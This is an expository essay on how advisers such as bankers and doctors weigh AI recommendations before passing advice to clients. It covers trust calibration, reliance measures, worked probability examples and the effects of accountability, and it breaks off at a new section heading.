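# How advisers should rely on AI recommendations they pass on to clients

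## The adviser, the model and the client

Financial advisers, doctors, lawyers and caseworkers now often consult an AI system before they tell a client what to do. The client hears the advice in the professional's own words and usually never sees the system. The professional has to decide how far to rely on the system's recommendation, and the client has to decide how far to rely on the professional. Most research covers one person and one machine, and few studies follow a recommendation from the system, through a professional, to the client who acts on it.

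One of the few took place at a large German savings bank. In 2021 the bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans to strangers, which earn interest if the borrower repays and lose money if the borrower defaults. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bank's staff advised on these loans. A banker first saw seven facts about a loan: the amount, the term, the interest rate, the monthly instalment, and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. She rated the risk and said whether a typical customer should invest. Then her screen showed a rating from a neural network trained on about a million past loans. The rating had seven steps, from extremely low to extremely high risk; "moderate", for instance, meant a predicted chance of default between 40 and 60 per cent. After seeing it, she could revise both answers.

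The rating was not yet advice. A risky loan can still be worth making if the interest is high enough, and the researchers deliberately withheld the network's own verdict on whether to invest, so that the bankers would have to think about it. The banker had to turn a risk rating, the terms of the loan and her own judgement into a plain recommendation. Customers then heard the recommendation and decided what to do with the money. (Banker and customer did not sit down together: the researchers passed on, at a later stage, the recommendation that the bankers had given most often for each loan.)

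The banker here is the adviser, the person who receives a recommendation and advises someone else. The neural network is the model. The customer is the client, who receives the advice and bears its consequences.

Someone who asks a chatbot directly is in a simpler position. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an online experiment, one group of participants discussed with ChatGPT-5.5 how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They read the answers first-hand and could ask again, object or change the question. The bank's customers could do none of this. A customer who hears "I would not invest in this one" cannot tell whether the banker repeated the model's view, softened it or overruled it, and so cannot separate the model's mistakes from the banker's. The customer also bears the loss if the banker trusts the model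 too much, whereas someone who asks a chatbot directly bears the loss from their own misplaced trust.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for both decisions comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI advice still builds on, begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

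Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a machine or another person, so the word fits the banker's view of the network as well as the customer's view of the banker. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the state of having taken one, but Lee and See call it an attitude to keep it separate from behaviour. They borrow a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that chain, the extent to which a decision follows the advice.

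People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but does not have the time to engage it. Conversely, a caseworker may think little of a risk score and follow it anyway, because overriding it takes a supervisor's signature and she has forty other files open. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies of people using AI under risk, finds that when people report trusting a system less, their reliance on it does not consistently fall to match. The charity experiment, as its full title reports, found that people preferred the AI's advice to a human's but did not change their behaviour in response to either. This evidence comes from people dealing directly with an adviser or a system, but it is still reason to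 be careful with surveys in which clients say how much they trust an adviser who uses AI, because the answers do not show what those clients would do.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in something and what it can do. Lee and See picture it as a diagonal line on a graph, with trust on one axis and capability on the other. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. They add two refinements that matter for advisers. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The bank's network predicted defaults correctly in 73 per cent of test cases, so a banker who expects it to be right about three times in four is well calibrated on average. But suppose, for illustration, that the network does much worse on self-employed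 borrowers. If she trusts its predictions equally for a freelance photographer and a salaried nurse, she will still be well calibrated on average, but her advice to the photographer's prospective lender will rely too heavily on the network.

Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour rather than attitude. It means following advice to the extent that its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Overreliance is following advice one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice one should have followed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 papers that measure these behaviours and explain why counting how often people agree with a system is not enough. A person who accepts everything a highly accurate system produces will score well without distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones.

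In the definitions that Raees and Papangelis set out, overreliance means accepting incorrect advice. An experimenter who knows the right answers can easily count such cases, but an adviser at work cannot. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of loan, and a banker follows one of its wrong recommendations with no sign that anything is amiss. The borrower defaults. The banker overrelied on the model under this definition, even though she did nothing wrong given what she could have known. It is fairer to judge an adviser's conduct by what she could have known, but most of the available figures are based on whether the advice turned out to be correct.

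The adviser and the client also have very different information on which to base their trust. Lee and See name three kinds: performance (how reliably the agent has done the job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it or, for a person, whether that person means well). A banker who handles hundreds of loans can learn how well the model performs, while a customer who takes out one loan may wait years for a single result. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing how able a particular engineer is. Many clients probably trust a banker or a doctor in the same way. That trust may be reasonable even though it isn't based on any information about the model the adviser has just consulted.

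### Measuring reliance

To measure how far a person follows advice, an experimenter has to know what the person would have done without it. Experimenters usually use the judge-advisor design, in which a "judge" makes a first estimate alone, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate. The change between the two estimates shows the effect of the advice. Psychologists first used this design with people in both roles. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a similar sequence with an AI system as the advisor. Yang and colleagues also used a two-round design, once for the bankers and once for the customers.

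When the estimates are numbers, the standard measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a banker first estimates the chance of default at 30 per cent, the model's estimate is 50, and she settles on 45. She has moved 15 of a possible 20 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. Her customer first guesses 25 per cent, hears 45 from her, and settles on 35, a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that they adopted it fully. The weight cannot be calculated when the first estimate already equals the advice, because the possible movement is zero. Nor does the measure apply to yes-or-no recommendations, for which researchers instead compare how often a person agrees with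 the advice before and after receiving it. The weight alone does not show whether someone relied on advice appropriately, since a weight of one is good judgement if the advice is sound but overreliance if it is faulty.

The banker in this example both judges the model's advice and advises her customer. An experiment with one person and one model covers only the first role, and an experiment with clients and human advisers covers only the second. Combining their results to describe the whole chain is an inference that could be wrong, since a banker who knows that a customer is waiting for her answer may treat the model differently from one who is only answering a researcher's questions. Another limitation is that participants in 20 of the 22 papers included novices, and only two papers had participants with experience of the field or of AI.

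### Intermediated use

People used technology on others' behalf before current AI systems existed. *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) studied two slums in Bangalore where many residents could not read, could not operate a phone or a video player, or could not afford one. Other people operated the devices for them. The paper distinguishes help with entering a request, help with understanding the output, and "surrogate usage", in which the helper does both.

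*Production of Use*, Sambasivan's 2012 dissertation, describes the same study in more detail and includes individual people's experiences. Sushila, a 45-year-old domestic worker, had her employer find her daughter's number in her phone, dial it and end the call. Janaki put a film into her new player but could not read the menu, so she got a friend's ten-year-old to work it. Surrogate usage is the case closest to professional advice. When women asked Sharanya, who worked for a local charity, about medical problems she did not feel able to advise on, she looked them up on medical websites, printed the pages and read them aloud. The women never touched the computer. Sambasivan calls such a person a "beneficiary-user" and insists that these people were not passive, because they set the purpose of the search, gave feedback and chose their helpers with care. For example, one 52-year-old woman went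 to her eight-year-old grandson about her phone and to a neighbour about the video player.

Like the Bangalore helpers, the banker uses a technology on someone else's behalf, but the parallel weakens beyond that. The helpers made up for missing literacy, skills or equipment, and a helper who dials a number does not have to judge whether the phone is right. A bank customer today may be able to use a chatbot without help, but wants the banker's judgement, including about when the model is wrong.

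### How common it has become

Professionals have taken up AI quickly. In January and February, 1,692 US physicians responded to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about use, 72 per cent used AI in their practice in at least one way, up from 48 per cent in 2024 and 38 per cent in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81 per cent includes the 9 per cent who were unsure what AI their practice offered.) Much of this use is paperwork and reading. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, and 19 per cent had AI draft replies to patients' messages. Seventeen per cent used it to assist with diagnosis, which is the use closest to the example of the banker with her risk rating.

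AI use has risen similarly among lawyers. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of attorneys who use AI rose from 30 per cent to 62 per cent in two years. Legal research was the most common purpose, and ChatGPT was the most widely used tool, well ahead of any product made for lawyers. Both surveys rely on self-reports and measure use, so a doctor who reads a model's summary and discards it counts the same as one who repeats it to the patient.

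### The forms the arrangement takes

The bank's arrangement is one of several, and results from one may not carry over to another. Clients do not always know that a model was involved. In their experiment, Yang and colleagues told some customers that the banker had worked with an AI system and gave others the same advice labelled as the banker's alone. Disclosure means telling the client that a model contributed and how. Without it, the client decides only how much to rely on the adviser and has no reason to ask about the model.

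Advisers also differ in how far they may change the model's recommendation. The bankers had the final say, and in 30 per cent of cases their final recommendation differed from the model's. A clerk who has to tell an applicant why the lender's system turned down a loan has no such freedom, so the clerk's reliance is mostly a matter of how strongly to vouch for the result, rather than whether to follow it.

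Who decides also varies. The bank's customers chose for themselves whether to invest. If a caseworker decides on a family's benefits herself, the family's reliance shows in whether they accept the decision or appeal. Medicine is often in between, because the doctor chooses what to offer and the patient agrees or refuses.

Finally, some clients can consult another source, which affects how well they can check the advice with reasonable effort. A patient may already have put the same symptoms to a chatbot. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30 per cent of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 per cent said that most of their patients told them so. These are doctors' impressions, and the true figures could be quite different. About two-thirds of the physicians were happy for patients to ask AI about medicines and side effects, while nearly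 half would rarely or never want them to use it to interpret a pathology result.

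## What calibrated reliance means when advice passes through two people

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An adviser who knows its record follows it on 80 questions and gives the opposite answer on the other 20. Her reliance matches the model's accuracy exactly, but her own accuracy depends on which 20 answers she rejects. If she picks them at random, she can expect to get 68 questions right: 64 by following the model when it is right and four by rejecting it when it is wrong. She would get 80 right by following it every time. If she rejects the 20 answers the model got wrong, she gets all 100 right.

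The adviser therefore has to tell good recommendations from bad ones case by case, and whether she can depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, she should always follow the model if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never if it is less accurate. If the model tends to fail on a recognisable kind of case, such as loans to the self-employed, she can rely on her own judgement for those cases and on the model for the rest.

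When advice passes through two people, the client faces the same task as the adviser, one step later. He has to tell her good advice from her bad, usually with much less information.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure this ability with the judge-advisor design. The person's first answer, the model's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the model merely confirms the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, because someone who already held that view has not shown any reliance by keeping it. The other four combinations give two measures:

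relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the model's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person starts wrong and the model is right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps their own correct answer ÷ all cases where the person starts right and the model is wrong

Suppose a banker misjudges 20 loans that the model gets right, and changes her mind about 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. On ten other loans she starts out right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her own judgment on seven, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. A score of one on both measures would mean that she always went with the correct judgment, whether hers or the model's. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical ideal, since nobody can detect random errors.

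They tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the model's answer, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced the model highlighted in the text. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed, going from 72 to 69 per cent.

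The group that stuck to its first answer in 72 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong also did so in 70 per cent of the cases where the model was right and they were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people who keep their answer about equally often in both situations are mostly ignoring the advice rather than telling good from bad. The highlighting group did slightly better, following 39 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them and 31 per cent of the incorrect advice.

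The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had mattered, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have hidden this drawback of the examples.

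An overall score can also rise without any improvement in judgement, if most of a model's advice is correct and people follow it somewhat more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that a model bases on several kinds of input, found that written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without, at 38 and 40 per cent. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the gain is not evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

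These experiments had no clients, and their measures only partly suit a chain of advice. In their review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis found that ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Ten papers instead took an older approach that includes cases where the person's first answer matches the model's. Under that approach, people overrely if they start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the model and keep it, even though the model didn't change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues had good reason to drop cases of agreement when studying one person. But it can be very useful for a client to know whether the adviser and the model reached the same answer separately.

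### Judging the decision or the outcome

Both measures require the experimenter to know which answers were right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance. If a banker follows the model on two identical loan applications and only one borrower repays, this approach counts the banker as right about one application and wrong about the other.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the model when people can expect it to do better than they would, regardless of how the case turns out.

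How accurate an adviser can expect a recommendation to be depends on what she knows. If she knows only the model's past accuracy, she can do no better than always follow it or never follow it. Knowing something about the case helps her decide when to follow it. Fok and Weld compare this with experienced photographers, who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in unusual scenes such as snow. The recommendation itself can also be informative. If a model almost never raises a false alarm, an adviser can accept its warnings and spend her time checking the cases it lets through. The client depends on the adviser to use that knowledge when advising.

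Recognising the model's errors is only part of the adviser's job. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. Avery is 80 per cent accurate alone and Blake 50 per cent, so with the model Avery reaches 82 per cent and Blake 55 per cent. They rely on the model equally well, but a client would be much better off with Avery.

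### Following too often and following at the wrong times

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in earlier experiments. People helped by a model often do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet researchers who look at individual cases find that most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like following it too much.

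Guo and colleagues separate how often someone follows a model from when they do so. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own first answer. They also imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. They call this decision-maker's score, which is the best possible, the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always following the model or always following the person, whichever is better on average. The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

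To separate the two kinds of mistake, they add a second ideal decision-maker, who has to follow the model exactly as often as the real person did but can choose the best occasions. This gives two losses:

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − person's actual score) ÷ possible gain

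Both losses are measured in payoff, so following the model too often causes only a small loss if the person's own judgment would have been only slightly better in the extra cases. If both the model and the person are only guessing, any level of reliance does equally well.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the model more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the model less would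 therefore have done little good, and Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people see where the model is likely to fail.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the model's estimate from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making an estimate first seems to have helped them follow the model about as often as they should, without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

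The size of these losses depends on an estimate of the best possible score. Nearly every case in such experiments is unique, so the ideal decision-maker in the main estimate in effect knows how each case turned out, which probably overstates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which errs toward understating the loss, and reached the same conclusions. Their method covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a banker who settles on a figure between her own and the model's.

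These results come from pairing one person with one model, but the method can also include a third party. Guo and colleagues distinguish a human recommender, an AI recommender and a decision-maker who sees both recommendations. In their experiments, one person was both the human recommender and the decision-maker. A bank customer makes the decision but hears only the banker's recommendation, so he can tell cases apart only if something in the banker's advice distinguishes them.

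*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers another way to think about what the adviser contributes. Its method measures how much a piece of information could add to the information already in someone's decisions, for any combination of human and AI judgements. A well-informed adviser can still add nothing if she only passes on an answer the client could have got from the model.

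### A worked example

The figures from here on are the author's own calculations, not experimental results. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay or default, and both are equally likely at first. The model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the adviser and the client are each right 70 per cent of the time on their own. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the model is wrong. The client never sees the model's answer.

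The sums are easiest in odds. The odds that the model's answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The adviser's own opinion is right seven times for every three times it is wrong. If she agrees with the model, the odds are multiplied by 7/3, and if she disagrees, they are divided by 7/3:

- agreement: 4 × 7/3 = 9.3 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance that the model is right
- disagreement: 4 ÷ 7/3 = 1.7 to 1, or a 63 per cent chance that the model is right

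The model's answer is the more likely one in both cases, so the adviser should recommend it even when she disagrees with it. Her recommendations will be right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than if she had passed on the model's answers without reading the file. But reading it lets her distinguish firm recommendations, which are right 90 per cent of the time, from hesitant ones, which are right 63 per cent of the time. The client benefits only if she tells him which kind he is getting, and she may not do so if she fears that hesitation will sound like incompetence.

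This adviser did the best she could by always following the model, because her own opinion is never strong enough to outweigh the model's answer. In Guo and colleagues' terms, using her opinion offers no possible gain over always following the model. The standard measures would still make her look careless, because her relative AI reliance is one and her relative self-reliance is zero.

If a client hears only "I recommend this" and his own opinion is the opposite, the chance that the recommendation is right falls from 80 per cent to 63, but it is still more likely to be right than his opinion. He should therefore follow the recommendation whether or not he agrees with it, and he will be right 80 per cent of the time.

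If he also hears how confident the adviser is, there are four situations to consider:

| Adviser's own opinion | Client's own opinion | Cases in 1,000 | Model right | Client's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | Agrees | 410 | 392 (96%) | Follow |
| Agrees with the model | Disagrees | 210 | 168 (80%) | Follow |
| Disagrees with the model | Agrees | 210 | 168 (80%) | Follow |
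| Disagrees with the model | Disagrees | 170 | 72 (42%) | Choose the other answer |

In the last row, the adviser and the client both doubt the model, and their doubts together are stronger evidence than its recommendation. By choosing the other answer, the client is right in 98 of those 170 cases, instead of the 72 he would get right by following the model. Over all 1,000 cases, he is right 826 times. The rule amounts to a majority vote among the model, the adviser and the client, although the client has heard only from the adviser.

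The same example shows how Guo and colleagues' two losses differ for a client. The client who always follows falls 2.6 points short of the best available result, and his loss is entirely a reliance loss. A client who makes the best use of the adviser's confidence follows 55 per cent of the recommendations that contradict his own opinion. Suppose another client also follows 55 per cent of them, but picks them at random, ignoring the adviser's confidence. His reliance level is ideal, yet he is right only 75.5 per cent of the time, less often than if he had followed every recommendation. His loss is entirely a discrimination loss.

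The adviser's confidence also has to vary with the case. If she were right 80 per cent of the time and said "I'm 80 per cent sure" about every recommendation, her confidence would match her record, but the client couldn't use it to tell which recommendations were more likely to be right.

A gain of 2.6 points is modest, and it depends on the client having useful knowledge. With these numbers, his doubts should overturn even a hesitant recommendation only if he is right more than 63 per cent of the time. But the example treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and with loans they rarely are. Suppose a default costs the client twice as much as a repaid loan earns him. He should then lend only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The chance is 90 per cent if the adviser and the model both expect repayment, so he should lend, but it is 63 per cent if the adviser passes on the model's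 prediction of repayment despite her own doubts, so he should not. The adviser's confidence therefore matters in this case even to a client who has no opinion.

### Counting the model twice

Suppose the adviser has given a hesitant recommendation, and the client then asks the same model and gets the same answer. If he treats this as new evidence from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, he multiplies the odds of 1.7 to 1 by four and gets 6.9 to 1. He now believes that the recommendation is 87 per cent likely to be right.

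The true figure is still 63 per cent. The adviser's recommendation was the model's answer, so the client was bound to hear it again whether it was right or wrong. The 87 per cent would be correct only if he had consulted a second, equally accurate model whose errors were independent of the first's.

This mistake can change his decision. When he and the adviser both doubt the model, the chance that it is right is 42 per cent, so he should choose the other answer. After counting the model a second time, he puts the chance at 75 per cent and follows it. If he does this every time, he is back to being right in 80 per cent of cases and loses the benefit of hearing the adviser's confidence. He will probably also feel more certain than before, because he thinks he has checked.

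An adviser can cause the same mistake even if the client looks nothing up. Suppose she says "the system and I both think this is sound" when she has only read the system's answer and found nothing to object to. The client hears two opinions and takes the recommendation to be 90 per cent reliable, when there is only one opinion and it is 80 per cent reliable. Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating sources as independent when they share information.

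### When the adviser and the model make the same mistakes

In the example so far, the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. In practice they may overlap, because both may work from the same incomplete file or because the adviser may form her opinion after seeing the model's answer. At the German savings bank, the bankers rated each loan before seeing the network's rating, so it could not influence their first opinion. But rating first would not help if a misleading loan application fooled both the banker and the network.

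Suppose the adviser is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but now makes the same mistake as the model in half of the cases where the model is wrong, rather than the 30 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Her agreement and disagreement are both weaker evidence about whether the model is right, because she and the model are more often wrong together. When she agrees, the chance that the model is right falls from 90 to 86 per cent, and when she disagrees, it rises from 63 to 67 per cent. The client should still choose the other answer when he and the adviser both doubt the model, but with this rule he is now right 81 per cent of the time instead of 82.6.

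If the adviser repeats more than five-eighths of the model's mistakes, the client should follow every recommendation, even those they both doubt. A client who does not know this and keeps rejecting them can do worse than if he had never heard her doubts. If she repeats three-quarters of the model's mistakes, he will be right 79 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent if he followed every recommendation. If she repeats all of them, the model is right in only 78 per cent of the cases where she agrees with it, slightly below its 80 per cent average, so her agreement is a weak reason to doubt the recommendation.

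A model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point by defining the value of information as how much it could reduce a person's expected loss if they used it as well as possible. Higher scores on a fixed test show that a model's answers have become more valuable on their own, but for someone who works with the model, the value of its answers combined with what they already know is usually what matters.

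Suppose the bank in the example could replace the model with one that is right 82 per cent of the time, but the adviser would repeat half of the new model's mistakes. The client could then be right at most 82 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent under the old model with independent errors. A bank that compared the models only on test accuracy would choose the new one, even though it serves clients slightly worse.

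## How advisers weigh a model's recommendation when they answer for the result

The advisers in the worked examples so far cared only about being right. A working adviser also has to answer for her advice. A client can complain or sue, a supervisor can review the file, and a regulator can ask why she overrode the bank's system. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation that you will have to justify your judgement to someone who can reward or punish you. An accountable adviser cares how a mistake will look to these people as well as how likely it is, and the model's recommendation affects how it will look.

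Answering for the result can give an adviser a reason to follow the model, because she can blame it if the client loses money. But if she follows it every time, her clients and employer may start to wonder why they need her, which gives her a reason to depart from it now and then.

### Answering for the method or for the result

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on when accountability reduces people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. The effect depends partly on whether people have to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Fok and Weld similarly distinguished judging reliance by strategy from judging it by outcome, but here an employer or a court does the judging instead of a researcher.

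Under process accountability, a banker isn't blamed when a loan that looked sound defaults, as long as her notes show that she read the application and compared it with the model's rating. Under outcome accountability, she is judged to have given bad advice because the loan defaulted, even if her notes show the same care.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) sets out the arguments for holding people accountable for how they make decisions and for holding them accountable for the results. Supporters of process accountability say it is unfair and inefficient to hold people responsible for results they cannot control. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that staff who answer only for procedure will follow it mechanically and cite best practice whenever something goes wrong. Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability. People who expect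 to explain their method give better-calibrated probabilities, search for information more thoroughly, and are less likely to keep putting money into a failing project.

The advantage does not hold for every task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability improved judgement when the task was relatively simple and people could weigh each piece separately, but not when they had to interpret the pieces in combination. Judging loans may well be the harder kind of task, since a long repayment term that is harmless for a salaried nurse can be risky for a freelance photographer.

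A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen comes closer to the situation of an adviser with a model. As Patil and colleagues describe it, the researchers gave participants an explicit rule for combining the evidence, and those who had to answer for the accuracy of their judgements were less likely to use it. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for something better than the established procedure. That helps only if they find something better. An adviser whose employer looks only at results may abandon a good model for the same reason.

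Participants in most of these experiments also did not know which methods their evaluator approved of, so they had to prepare for any objection, whereas employees generally do know. Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability can then turn into conformity, because the easiest way to look careful is to do what everyone accepts as careful. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his account, people think more self-critically only if they expect, before deciding, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

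Most advisers who use AI have some idea of what the people they answer to want. For example, a doctor whose hospital has bought a diagnostic system and counts how often staff override it has a fair idea of what the hospital wants. Professionals can give in to this kind of pressure. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, staged a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

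Accountability therefore has no fixed effect on reliance. It probably makes an adviser rely more on the model if her supervisor favours it, and less if her client distrusts machines. This is an inference, because these experiments did not study advisers passing a model's recommendation to clients.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model defensive reliance mathematically. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one after receiving an algorithm's recommendation. Each has information the other lacks. For example, a judge deciding on bail hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants. If the decision-maker cared only about good decisions, a recommendation she understood correctly could never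 do harm. But McLaughlin and Spiess assume that she also suffers personally when she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

They give two reasons for the assumption. The first is that departing from a recommendation may trigger an audit or a public backlash. The second is that psychologists have long found that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and the recommendation may set the reference point from which people measure both.

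The banker's loans show how this works. As in an earlier example, suppose a default costs the client two units for every unit that a repaid loan earns. The bank's network gave only a risk rating, so suppose also that the model now says plainly whether to lend. The banker can make two kinds of mistake, and each may go with the model or against it:

| Model's recommendation | Banker's mistake | Client's loss | Cost to the banker |
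|---|---|---|---|
| Do not lend | Recommends a loan that defaults | 2 | 2 + extra blame |
| Do not lend | Advises against a loan that would have been repaid | 1 | 1 |
| Lend | Recommends a loan that defaults | 2 | 2 |
| Lend | Advises against a loan that would have been repaid | 1 | 1 + extra blame |

A banker who cares only about the client should recommend a loan if the chance of default is no more than 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one-third. The extra blame shifts that limit:

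limit when the model advises against lending = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + extra blame)

limit when the model advises lending = (1 + extra blame) ÷ (1 + 2 + extra blame)

Suppose a default after the model's warning would bring her three extra units of blame. Her limit drops from 33 per cent to 17, so she will now advise against a loan with a 25 per cent chance of default, even though the client would gain a quarter of a unit from it on average. Suppose instead that she faces one extra unit of blame for turning down a good loan that the model favoured. Her limit then rises from 33 per cent to 50, and she will recommend a loan with a 40 per cent chance of default, on which the client loses a fifth of a unit on average.

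In both cases she has already taken the model's recommendation into account and knows exactly how likely a default is. Her reliance on the model is miscalibrated, but showing her its track record would not help, because her trust in it is already perfectly calibrated.

McLaughlin and Spiess also give an example from which one can calculate the damage. The adviser and the model each see a different score between zero and one, with every value equally likely, and the loan defaults if the two scores add up to one or more. The model recommends lending if its own score is one-half or less. The figures in this table are the author's own calculations, using their example and the costs above:

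| What the adviser does | Client's loss per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|
| Decides without a model | 333 units |
| Uses the model and weighs only the client's losses | 167 units |
| Also fears three units of blame for a default after a warning | 177 units |
| Never recommends a loan after a warning | 208 units |
| Always follows the model, whatever it recommends | 375 units |

Moderate fear of blame does little damage here. Even an adviser who never contradicts a warning keeps three-quarters of the model's benefit, as long as she uses her own judgement when the model favours lending. But an adviser who always follows the model leaves her client worse off than with no model, because she ignores her own information and the model's cut-off of one-half suits only an adviser who uses it. If the designers moved the cut-off to one-third, the best value for a model that everyone follows, the client would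 lose 333 units, the same as without a model.

More generally, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the extra penalty can never improve decisions, and that in some settings giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. The distortion is greatest in difficult cases, because an adviser who thinks either answer could be right has little to lose by siding with the algorithm. An adviser who is certain of the answer runs no risk of a mistake, so the threat of blame does not affect her. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should bring up the recommendation advisers are more afraid to go against less often, or give none when its prediction is uncertain, which leaves the adviser free to use what she knows.

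Their work is theoretical, contains no data, and describes someone who makes the decision herself. A client who can question or refuse the advice may undo some of the distortion, but he would first have to realise that the adviser was protecting herself.

The model covers only the pressure to follow the AI, but similar arithmetic can describe an adviser who wants to prove her worth. Suppose recommending a good loan after the AI has warned against it earns her one unit of reputation, and she faces no extra blame. Her limit after a warning is then (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 2), or 50 per cent. The credit she gets when a loan succeeds will lead her to back some loans that lose the client money on average.

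### Whether jurors blame a doctor who overrides the model

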